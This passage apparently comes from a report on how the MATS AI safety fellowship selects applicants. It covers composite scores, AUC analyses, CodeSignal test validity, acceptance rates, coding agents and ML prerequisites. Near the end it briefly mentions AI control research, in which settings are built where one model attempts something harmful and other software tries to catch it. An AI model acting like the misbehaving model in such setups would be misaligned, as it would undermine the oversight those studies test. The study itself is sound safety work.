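| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |

The rows overlap because applicants could choose several tracks, and they chose about one and a half on average. Someone who chose both Empirical and Theory and received an offer appears in both rows, whichever kind of stream made the offer. In the table, Compute Infrastructure applicants passed every stage at a lower rate than Empirical applicants, although the accompanying text says they passed most stages at a higher rate.

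### The formula and the relevance multiplier

For the Empirical track, MATS computed the score like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is a multiplier based on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. It applies only to research skills, which make up half the score. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the governance tracks used a different rubric that replaced technical execution with analytical communication and had separate multipliers for policy and technical relevance.

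Suppose the graders mark everything out of ten. Two applicants get 8 for every skill, but one has done research directly relevant to her chosen streams and the other's research is distant from them. The table shows what each part adds to the score and includes some variations.

| Invented applicant | Research | Technical | Soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience, 8 for everything | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
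| Adjacent experience, 8 for everything | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Distant experience, 8 for everything | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Distant experience, 8 for research, 10 for the rest | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Distant experience, 10 for everything | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |

The multiplier lowers the score of the applicant with distant experience by 1.6 points. Perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills would recover only 1.0 of those points. To match an applicant with good marks in every category, she would need full marks in all of them, including research.

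A difference of 1.6 points could easily decide whether a mentor read her application. Her 6.4 would be about 2.56 on MATS's real scale, which ran from 0 to 4. MATS let 14 people into Stage 3 for their coding-test results after they had missed the bar on the main score, and they averaged 2.55.

An outsider may also lose points for ML engineering. A physicist whose research the graders call distant, and who gets a 2 for ML engineering and an 8 for everything else, would score 5.35. MATS doesn't require ML experience, and the formula doesn't disqualify her, but her score is a third lower than the 8.0 that an equally able researcher from inside the field would get. She loses points partly for her research subject and partly for a skill that people mostly acquire by working in the field.

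There is a reasonable case for some discount, because a twelve-week programme leaves little time to catch up and research skill doesn't transfer perfectly. Knowing which experiment to run next in optics, for example, may not help much with language models. It's much less clear why the discount should be 40%, or why it should be the same for a fellow who might spend another year on the extension.

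MATS chose the weights and multipliers by judgement and tested them afterwards. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* refitted the weights to predict which applicants the streams would rank, using 480 people with complete grades. The fitted version had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the original, and the margins of error overlapped widely. It gave ML engineering no weight and more than tripled the weight of mathematics. Changing the multipliers improved the AUC by less than 0.01 at best, and the analysis found no reason to change them.

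That conclusion assumes the streams chose the right people. If mentors prefer people with familiar backgrounds, a multiplier that favours those backgrounds will predict their choices well, whether or not the preference is wise. The test also includes only people who reached Stage 3, so it can't show whether the multiplier was wrong to exclude any outsiders before then.

### Why the AUC is 0.82 or 0.68

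The same problem affects the main result about the score. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that the score predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 Empirical applicants. The AUC was only 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams in Stage 3. (The table of tracks has 638 Empirical applicants at this stage, another unexplained discrepancy in the analysis.) It was lower for this group because the score itself largely decided who got to Stage 3.

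Streams ranked 147 Empirical applicants and left 1,536 unranked. The AUC compares each ranked applicant with each unranked one. In 58% of these pairs, the unranked person is one of 892 who never reached stream review, so no mentor considered them. Based on the published figures, the ranked applicant scored higher in about 93% of those pairs. In the other 42%, where mentors could have chosen either person, the ranked applicant scored higher 68% of the time. Across all pairs, the figure is 82%.

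The circularity would be plainer if MATS had let the same number of people through purely on their scores and the streams had then picked from them at random. Every ranked applicant would have a higher score than all 892 of those excluded and, on average, a higher score than half of the others who got through. The AUC for the whole pool would be about 0.79, even though the mentors' choices had nothing to do with the score.

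So 0.68 is a better measure of how far the mentors agreed with the score. It is probably a bit too low, because everyone in the sample had already passed a selection (an effect known as range restriction). Mentors would presumably have turned down many of the 892 as well, and those agreements don't count towards the 0.68. MATS could estimate the AUC without the cut by sending the streams a random sample of low scorers without identifying them as such.

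MATS didn't do that, but some applicants did bypass the score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows three groups, including 14 people let in for their coding-test results. Five of those 14 (36%) got a ranking, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants in Stage 3. MATS also added 118 people on the language model's recommendation, to fill out the lists of particular streams, and 11% of them got a ranking.

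One group of applicants had already worked with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online programme for about 32 candidates, some of whom would continue to the full fellowship. Twenty-three of his trainees also appear in MATS's central data. Five of the nine who passed Stage 2 got a ranking (56%), as did eight of the 14 who didn't pass (57%).

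The groups are tiny, and most of the rankings for people who had failed Stage 2 probably came from Nanda himself. According to the analysis, these 14 were correctly marked as below the bar because their scores were low. That is true but rather beside the point, because a mentor who had seen five weeks of somebody's work apparently found the score no help in deciding whom to keep. One would expect this if the score is mainly a proxy for what a mentor learns by working with a person.

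In May 2026 it was too early to tell whether high scorers do better research, because the summer fellows had only just started and had no mentor ratings. The closest available evidence came from a take-home test that Anthropic designed for one large group of mentors. Among 87 applicants who took it, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the score and the test result. With so few people, all of them already selected, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.26. The score may still be useful for removing hopeless applications, but there is little evidence that it can rank the remaining applicants.

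### Acceptance rates since 2022

Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, so entry seems to have become much harder and then slightly easier. The long-term fall is too large to be an artefact of counting, but the recent rise is less certain.

MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors. If Kidd's 4.3% refers to those fellows, roughly 2,280 people applied, close to the 2,203 who applied the following summer. The acceptance rate would then have risen mainly because MATS had more mentors and therefore more places. But the 2026 rate is based on offers, and some people decline them. Based on the 120 fellows MATS announced, it would be 5.4%. The 2,203 also excludes duplicate applications, which Kidd's total may include.

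The choice of denominator can change the acceptance rate much more than this. Kidd also gave a rate of about 7% for summer 2025, counting only applicants who completed every stage. The closest available figure for summer 2026 is 16%, or 126 offers among the 804 people who reached stream review. The 2026 figure mostly leaves out people MATS had already screened out, whereas Kidd's leaves out people who didn't finish, so the higher rate doesn't mean that applicants' chances doubled. An applicant comparing programmes by their advertised acceptance rates would need to know whom each rate counts.

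A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that a programme selects well. A short application form attracts people who are only mildly interested. If another thousand weak candidates had applied in summer 2026, the rate would have dropped below 4% without changing who got in.

### The later rounds of 2026

MATS has since moved towards testing applicants rather than judging them mainly on what they say they have done. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 people took a test of research taste in the summer round, when the test was optional for each stream. For the autumn 2026 programme, MATS introduced standardised assessments in Stage 2 for some tracks.

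*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the autumn process from an applicant's side. The research-taste test presented a fictional situation involving AI and asked for hypotheses and priorities for following them up. The coding test was largely about writing good evaluations of a language model's output, with help from an AI assistant. Each test took about an hour and a half. The writer reports scoring 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and still getting into a stream run by OpenAI's safety team.

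The writer got in with no ML experience on their CV, but they had already published three papers in automated planning and mathematics, one with a well-known co-author, and interned at a large technology company. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, more than half of it writing about 4,500 words for nine streams, eight of which rejected them.

For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS added a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the first form. Empirical applicants who pass Stage 1 then take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and the coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Only those who advance write applications to streams. This order saves people who would fail the tests from writing thousands of words first, but it is harder on people with full-time jobs or children, who have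 to find an uninterrupted afternoon for an assessment before any mentor has shown interest.

Mentors still make the main decision at the end. MATS then matches their rankings with the applicants' preferences, so each successful applicant receives a single offer. For a physicist from outside ML, the tests are a better way than a CV to show how she thinks. How much they help her depends on how much weight MATS gives them and on whether the implementation test rewards general programming ability or familiarity with ML tools.

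## Programming ability and how it is measured

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a language model gives riskier advice to users who claim to be experts. She writes a few hundred questions in two versions, sends each to the model several times, has a second model grade the answers, and plots the difference. The code might run to a few hundred lines, most of which she will throw away when the project ends. It isn't hard to write by the standards of commercial software, but a mistake often produces a believable number instead of a crash. If her script cuts off long answers, and the model gives self-described experts longer ones, the script will remove more of the warnings that come at the end of their answers, and she will report a difference that doesn't exist.

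An engineer on a safety team at an AI company might spend a week changing a training system that many colleagues depend on. The change might be only twenty lines long, but he has to find the right place for it in code he didn't write, avoid breaking anyone else's work and explain it to a reviewer.

"Programming ability" therefore covers at least three abilities, and selectors tend to use a different proxy for each.

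| Ability | Usual proxy | What the proxy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing correct code quickly | A timed test | Whether the person knows what code to write |
| Running ML experiments | A public repository | Who or what wrote the code, and whether the person notices wrong results |
| Working in a large shared codebase | Years of professional experience | How well the person did the job |

The timed test in MATS's selection data is a narrow proxy for programming ability. According to CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021), candidates get 90 minutes to build one small project in four levels, and a full solution takes 110 to 160 lines. In the published example, candidates build a simplified file-hosting service. They first write functions to upload and copy files, then add a search, then make files expire, and finally let the user restore the service to an earlier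 state. Untidy code at the start slows candidates down later, so the test measures some design skill as well as speed. But it excludes third-party libraries, including the standard ML tools, and a 160-line program is far smaller than the codebases that Jones described at Anthropic.

The CodeSignal score is also capped at 600, so it can't distinguish a candidate who earns full marks early from one who does so in the last minute. *Advice/Preparation for CodeSignal Industry Coding Framework Test & Reflections* reports a perfect score with 20 minutes to spare.

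Different kinds of research also need different amounts of programming. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, applicants whose software engineering grade was one standard deviation higher had about 63% higher odds of being ranked by streams working on AI control and oversight, which design safeguards against models that misbehave. For interpretability streams, the increase was about 9%, and mathematics mattered far more than software engineering. (The percentages are this report's conversions of MATS's coefficients.) These estimates rest on at most 59 ranked applicants for control and oversight and 41 for interpretability, and have no published margins of error, so their exact sizes mean little. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that one programming standard could suit every stream.

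### Years of experience as a predictor

Years of experience, which employers have long used to judge applicants, appears to be a weak predictor of job performance. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 samples of workers from many occupations. Experience gained before joining an organisation had a correlation of 0.06 with later job performance, which means it explained less than half of one per cent of the variance. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation to 0.07. Prior experience had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in training and zero with whether people left the organisation.

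Later work also found that years of job experience are a weak predictor of performance. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and concluded that most predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. A comparison table from Master-HR lists the estimate for years of job experience as 0.18 in a standard 1998 review and 0.07 in theirs. The 2022 figure may draw on many of the same studies as the 2019 one, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

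This is probably because years of experience measure how long somebody held a job, not how well they did it. In a post for LSE's business blog about their 2019 analysis, Van Iddekinge and his colleagues added that the same job title can mean quite different work in different organisations. He told Florida State University, in *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), that employers shouldn't ignore experience, but that their current ways of measuring it don't appear very effective.

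Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience was somewhat more predictive than average when people had just started a new job. A three-month fellow is new for most of the programme, so a year of employment might be a better predictor for a fellowship than for a permanent job. This result came from a small subset of the studies, though.

Evidence specific to programmers is a little more favourable. In *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) gave five programming tasks to 104 professional Java developers at companies in Poland and Ukraine. Years as a software developer had a correlation of 0.28 with measured skill. Picking the more experienced of two developers would find the better programmer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The companies' own grades of junior, intermediate and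 senior had a correlation of only 0.14 with measured skill, and 26% of the senior developers were in the bottom quarter for skill.

Experience was also more useful in one company than in the other, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.22. A selector reading CVs from applicants at dozens of employers cannot tell which kind of company each one comes from.

But the largest program in these tasks had 979 lines, and developers who solved the tasks typically took between 8 and 39 minutes on each. Jørgensen and colleagues were therefore measuring something closer to performance on a timed test than to the engineer's work on the shared training system. Experience may still be a good proxy for ability in the engineer's kind of work, but a minimum experience requirement is much harder to justify for a research fellowship, where a fellow may write a few hundred lines alone.

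### Three cohorts of CodeSignal scores

A timed test at least measures what somebody can do. MATS used the same CodeSignal assessment in three rounds before summer 2026 (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0), and can compare participants' scores with their mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating | Approximate 95% interval (author's calculation) |
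|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.709 (0.634 to 0.778) | 57 | −0.106 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.703 (0.634 to 0.762) | 70 | −0.184 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.783 (0.743 to 0.821) | 71 | +0.022 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Applicants with higher CodeSignal scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but they didn't get better ratings once admitted. MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox" and treats it as significant evidence against using the score in selection. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reaches the same conclusion with a model that includes other facts about each applicant. The test's weight in that model was small or negative in every cohort.

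The admission figures may slightly overstate the link between test scores and admission. MATS recorded a score of zero for people it caught cheating and presumably rejected nearly all of them, which strengthens the correlation between low scores and rejection. The analysis doesn't include the number of people caught.

The ratings are a bigger problem because none of them measures programming. Mentors rated domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averaged the four. There is no obvious reason why building a toy file server should predict knowledge of AI safety. Mission alignment had the most negative correlation with the test in cohort 7.0 (−0.29) and tied with safety knowledge for the most negative in cohort 8.0 (both −0.33). Research execution, the closest of the four to programming, had correlations of −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04.

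Even the research execution rating is an imperfect measure. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single "overall quality" factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything about it higher. Ratings are also bunched together. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, half of the fellows in cohort 8.0 had averages between about 6.6 and 7.8 out of 10. Such small differences would be hard to predict with any test.

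### Does this make the coding test useless?

People usually defend a test with results like these by citing range restriction, because mentors rate only the people already selected. Calculations in the rest of this discussion are the author's own unless credited to MATS or another source.

Suppose test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants, and both are scaled to have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Each extra point on the test then goes with 0.40 of a point more in performance, on average. Factors the test doesn't capture add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.92, because 0.40² + 0.92² is about 1.

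Now admit only the top 8% on the test, roughly the share of tested applicants admitted to cohort 8.0. They all have high scores, so the spread of their scores falls from 1 to about 0.40. The test's contribution to differences in performance falls with it, from 0.40 to about 0.16, while everything else still contributes 0.92. The correlation among those admitted is

0.16 / √(0.16² + 0.92²) ≈ 0.17

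An extra point on the test still predicts as much difference in a fellow's work as before, but the fellows' scores vary so little that other factors account for nearly all the differences in their work.

A correlation of 0.17 is very hard to detect in one cohort. With 70 fellows, the measured correlation would usually fall between −0.07 and 0.39, and it would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. MATS would need around 270 fellows for an 80% chance of detecting it.

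The pooled sample of 198 across the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. This interval excludes 0.17, so range restriction of this kind can't reconcile the data with a true correlation of 0.40.

The example also makes the test look too good, because MATS didn't admit the top 8% of scorers. If it had, the AUC for admission would have been 1, but it was about 0.70. With an AUC that low, fellows' scores would be nearly as spread out as applicants', with about 94% of the original standard deviation if scores follow a bell curve. The test therefore needs much less correction for range restriction than the low admission rate suggests. Personnel researchers have made a similar mistake on a large scale. Sackett and colleagues lowered so many estimates mainly because earlier researchers had assumed too much range restriction and overcorrected for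 it.

Selection can also weaken the correlation by admitting weaker coders who have other strengths. Someone who got into MATS with a poor coding score probably had something else to offer, such as a strong paper or a good reference, while someone with a brilliant score could get in with less. Among fellows, low scores would then go with other strengths, which would raise the weaker coders' ratings. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) demonstrates this with simulated job applicants. Norvig had claimed that success in programming contests went with worse performance at Google, though he later said the correlation had disappeared once Google had more data. In the simulation, contest skill and job performance are positively correlated among all applicants, but negatively correlated among those hired if the employer gives contests too much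 weight.

To estimate how much selection could hide at MATS, suppose that MATS chose people on an overall impression that had a correlation of 0.36 with the coding score, which would produce an AUC of about 0.70. Suppose also that this impression had a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, which is a guess. A true correlation of 0.40 between the test and performance would then appear as about 0.30 among fellows, far above what MATS found, while a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as almost exactly zero.

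The data are strong evidence that the test doesn't predict mentors' ratings well, but there could easily be a weak relationship. MATS is probably right to give the score little weight, though three cohorts are too few to show that it "predicts nothing."

There is some evidence that the CodeSignal test measures engineering. In summer 2026, 87 applicants completed Anthropic's take-home test, a five-hour research-engineering task, and all of them had also taken the CodeSignal test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* gives the correlation between the two tests as 0.15, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.36. This result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a useful one, though MATS's overall summary lists it as no signal. By then MATS was using a customised version of the CodeSignal test, so the result is an imperfect check on the earlier cohorts.

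A more favourable result for the test is weaker than it looks, because the comparison group's scores are so low that they look more like missing grades than weak applicants. MATS says that the 14 people it let in for their coding scores "added clear value" compared with the bottom 14 who had advanced normally, none of whom got a ranking. Those bottom 14 averaged 0.06 on the main score, compared with 2.46 for everyone at that stage.

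MATS could settle the question by testing all applicants and sealing the scores until the programme ends, so that nobody gets in because of a high score or needs another strength to compensate for a low one. About 200 fellows, or two cohorts, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. If MATS wanted to use the test as a cut-off, it would also have to admit some low scorers at random, since its other selection criteria might still leave too few of them. It would also help if an engineer who has never met the fellows graded their code, so that the outcome measures programming and not a mentor's general opinion.

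Until then, a mistake in the score could affect more than one application. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes reusing a CodeSignal result from an application to Anthropic. That saved 90 minutes, but someone who does unusually badly on the test once might carry the same low score from one employer to the next.

### What coding agents change

All of these proxies date from when applicants wrote the code themselves. AI coding agents can now write, run and debug code, which might make programming ability either less or more important.

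Employers interviewed for MATS Research in late 2025 mostly expected the standard of programming they required to rise. They said senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors because seniors noticed when generated code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors, they said, often accepted the output as it was and built "spaghetti code" that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and would place more value on the ability to direct AI systems.

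Controlled trials seem to contradict the claim about seniors. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, in which AI assistance raised productivity by 26% on average. The gain was mostly among juniors, while seniors who knew their codebase showed little or none. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a trial of early-2025 tools in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they had predicted that it would make them at least 20% faster.

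The trials and the interviews may both be right, because they measured different things. Completed tasks measure speed, so a junior who finishes more of them can look productive even if the code is tangled and hard to change later. The tools have also changed. *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that nearly all the studies it reviews looked at one developer with one assistant, whereas the interviewees described agents that build whole features. The trials are better evidence about the tools they tested, but less relevant to a fellow starting in 2027.

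*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) looks more directly at how people use agents, drawing on 13 observations and 99 survey responses. It found that developers with at least three years' experience planned the work, supervised the agents and kept them away from core business logic and complex tasks. This fits the employers' account of seniors, but the study had no comparison group of juniors, so it can't show that juniors behave differently.

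AI companies are producing much more code than they used to. Anthropic reports that the number of changes its engineers merge each day grew more than tenfold, until the system for storing and combining code became its biggest development bottleneck. More merged code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, but a person or a program has to check it.

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes how AI affected one hiring test. Hume leads a team of performance engineers, who make AI models run efficiently on specialised chips. His take-home test asked candidates to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 people completed it. It required no ML knowledge, and several of the team's best engineers were hired straight from their undergraduate degrees because they did well on it.

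Candidates taking Hume's test could use AI, as they would on the job. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's model. A newer version of Claude then outscored almost everyone within the time limit, so Hume made the test harder. Several months later, another version matched the best human score under the new two-hour limit. His current test consists of strange puzzles that allow only a tiny set of instructions, chosen because Claude's training data contains little like them. He is fairly happy with the early results but regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

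The job also changed. Hume says performance engineers now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. The interviewees said something similar about seniors. Hume also notes that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context, which makes it hard to replace CodeSignal with another 90-minute test.

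He could have banned AI, but he doubted that he could enforce a ban and wanted people to show what they could add. Other selectors have set different rules, and some have changed them. In February 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an Anthropic form that asked applicants not to use AI assistants. By July the company had dropped the blanket ban, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Dataconomy (2025), applicants could now use Claude to polish their materials, but they could use it in take-home tests only if the instructions allowed it, and they could not use AI in live interviews without Anthropic's specific permission. Datadog, a software company, tests individual skill in live technical sessions.

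If a test is unsupervised, banning AI may mainly reward people who ignore the ban. On MATS's research-taste test in summer 2026, applicants whom MATS labelled as having cheated with AI tools scored high, although MATS found that streams rarely ranked them. MATS could exclude only the people it caught, and it has since recommended a more explicit policy on AI use, partly for fairness. Banning AI also means that a coding test measures whether someone can write code unaided, which fellows seldom need to do any more. A test that allows AI measures how well they direct an agent, provided the task is too hard for the agent to finish alone.

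### The case that the barrier is falling

The employers compared senior engineers with junior ones, but for someone who can barely program, the relevant comparison is between having an agent and having no programmer at all. A psychologist with a good idea for testing how models respond to claims of expertise might once have needed a collaborator for several weeks. An agent could now write the few hundred lines of code in an afternoon. The social scientists whom Irving and Askell wanted in 2019 would find such research easier to do today.

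The trials give this view some support, because the least experienced people tended to gain the most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study that found the same pattern in customer support, where AI raised staff productivity by 14% to 15% on average but by 34% for novices. Hume's test also shows that delegating to AI could produce better work than a typical applicant for a demanding engineering job, at least on a self-contained problem with a clear score.

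Research code seldom comes with a clear score. When the script in the expert-advice study cuts off long answers, the agent may report that everything ran successfully, and the plot will look fine. The software trials also tested working developers, so their finding that less experienced developers gain more is weak evidence that people who can't program can manage without learning to.

Some checks don't require much programming, however. The psychologist could read fifty of the raw answers, which would probably reveal that they stop in mid-sentence. She could also run the analysis on made-up data where she knows the correct result, or have the experiment rebuilt from scratch and compare the numbers. Someone who habitually does these checks may be safer with an agent than a fluent programmer who doesn't. For small experiments, the requirement could become knowing how to catch a wrong result,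 plus enough programming to investigate when something looks odd. An engineer changing a shared training system would still need much more programming skill.

Even if coding agents make the work accessible to more people, they don't create more places. A programme with 120 places that attracts another 500 capable applicants has to reject 500 more people. If nearly all applicants can produce working code, the programme will have to select on something else.

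## Machine learning background: courses, degrees and neighbouring sciences

A programme could instead select on knowledge of ML. This is harder to define than programming skill, because "a strong ML background" can mean anything from a good mark in one university course to five years of published research.

### What a strong background contains

The mathematics comes first, and there isn't much of it. One computer science course at Brown University requires linear algebra, calculus, basic probability and statistics, and the ability to write short proofs. Linear algebra describes how each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word, and probability theory provides a measure of how wrong it was. Calculus then shows which way to change each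 weight to reduce the error.

For example, a network with a single weight, *w*, might predict *w* times its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The derivative of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. Training multiplies the derivative by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* becomes 2.6, the prediction 5.2 and the error 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.3, *w* overshoots to 5.8, and the error rises to about 31 and keeps growing with every further step.

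Anybody who has taken calculus can follow this, but it takes practice to look at the graph of a real training run and guess whether the learning rate is too high or the data has a bug. Beyond the mathematics, much of what people mean by an ML background is practical knowledge of this kind.

Most current safety research also requires some understanding of the transformer, the network design behind large language models. A transformer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers and lets each position draw on information from earlier positions to predict what comes next. How well a person needs to know this depends on what they will do. Students using MIT's *ML Fundamentals* to prepare for a reading group only need to describe the basic architecture and explain roughly how training works. A fellow doing interpretability has to record the numbers inside a transformer, change some of them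 and run it again.

Reading current papers critically is harder still, because the reader has to judge whether the experiment supports the claim. For example, if a new training method beats the old one by two points but the researchers ran each method only once, the difference might come from the random starting weights, and a second run might reverse it.

People learn these parts in different places. A semester course usually covers the basics of training and may not reach transformers. ML Safety Scholars, a course for students, covers material from MIT's introductory ML course in its first two weeks and recommends that material to most students, even those who have taken ML before. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that concentrates on the parts safety researchers use.

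| Part of the background | Semester course | ARENA | Doctorate in ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra, calculus, probability | Assumed | Assumed, with some preparatory exercises | Assumed, then used for years |
| Training small networks | Yes | Yes, in an optional first week | Yes |
| Building a transformer and examining its internals | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the topic |
| Designing sound experiments | Rarely | A little, mostly in a one-week project | Yes |
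| Choosing research questions | No | Barely | Yes, with a good supervisor |
| Judging whether a result matters for safety | No | Some | Only if people nearby care about it |

### ARENA

ARENA's ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. ARENA looks for people who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, care about AI safety and have thought about how they could contribute. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview. Successful applicants do about eight hours of reading and exercises beforehand. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, so someone with a job has to go up to five weeks without pay.

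ARENA's latest results come from its eighth round, in May and June 2026. It asked participants to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course, and to estimate how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Content, autumn 2026 | Self-rating before and after, summer 2026 | Estimated time alone, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the software library most researchers use | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
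| 1 | Building a GPT-2 model; interpretability | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, including training on human feedback | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| 3 | Evaluations: building benchmarks and agents; introduction to AI control | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 4 | One-week research project | – | – |

On these estimates, four weeks of teaching replaced nearly ten weeks of private study. Participants were judging their own progress on a course they had enjoyed, and no test checked their estimates. Some also said they got through only about half of the interpretability material. The differences between weeks are perhaps more useful than the totals. Participants thought they could have taught themselves to build evaluations in little more than a week, so a lack of ML experience should be a smaller obstacle for a project on evaluations than for one on reinforcement learning.

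People who study alone may also fail to finish. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a part-time course that teaches ARENA's material in weekly Saturday sessions. Participants' estimates of their chance of completing the curriculum independently averaged 41.8%, and nine of 19 gave estimates of 30% or lower. Someone who completes it alone has shown persistence as well as knowledge, but this is hard to verify from a line on a CV.

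ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round. Its summary says it made 30 offers, but its detailed account says it selected 35 people, eight of whom couldn't attend, which matches the 27 who started. Of the 26 who finished, six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all secured before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a result of being at ARENA. These figures are from the last day of the course, when it was too early to expect much more, and they don't yet show that ARENA gets people jobs.

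The 26 people were not beginners either. Twelve held or were pursuing doctorates, eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, and ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a shorter programme held in summer 2025, required only basic familiarity with linear algebra, Python and AI safety, and had participants build a small GPT-2 in two weeks.

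### How the requirement varies with the research

In summer 2026, software engineering skill helped applicants more with control and oversight streams than with interpretability streams, according to a MATS analysis. The analysis also covers four other grades and a third group of streams, those working on dangerous-capability evaluations.

| | Interpretability | AI control and oversight | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
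|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Applicants | 604 | 627 | 699 |
| Ranked | 41 | 59 | 60 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| ML engineering | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | +0.46 | −0.43 |

The lower five rows show standardised coefficients, which give the change in the log-odds of being ranked when one grade is a standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. A coefficient of +1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2. An applicant with a 7% chance of being ranked by an interpretability stream would have about a 19% chance if her mathematics grade were one standard deviation higher. The same improvement in her ML engineering grade would raise her chance to only about 9%.

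Mathematics probably matters so much in interpretability because the work is largely linear algebra. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a user's claim to be an expert. She can look for a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers that separates conversations with the claim from those without it, then test whether moving the numbers along that direction changes the model's answers. The code is short, but she has to understand what the direction does and doesn't show. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda recommends only a rough grounding in ML and warns readers not to go overboard. For PyTorch, he suggests being able to fit a straight line to data on a GPU.

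Interpretability mentors may still care about ML engineering, because the coefficient measures only what the ML engineering grade adds once the other grades are known. Someone with strong research in a relevant area has usually learned the engineering by doing that research, so the research grade already reflects much of it. Everyone in the sample had also passed an earlier stage that gave considerable weight to ML engineering.

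For control and oversight, software engineering and soft skills have the largest coefficients. Mathematics has a strongly negative weight for these streams in the text of the analysis, but its coefficient in the table is +0.15. The importance of software engineering is plausible, because control research often involves building a realistic setting in which one model attempts something harmful and other software tries to catch it.

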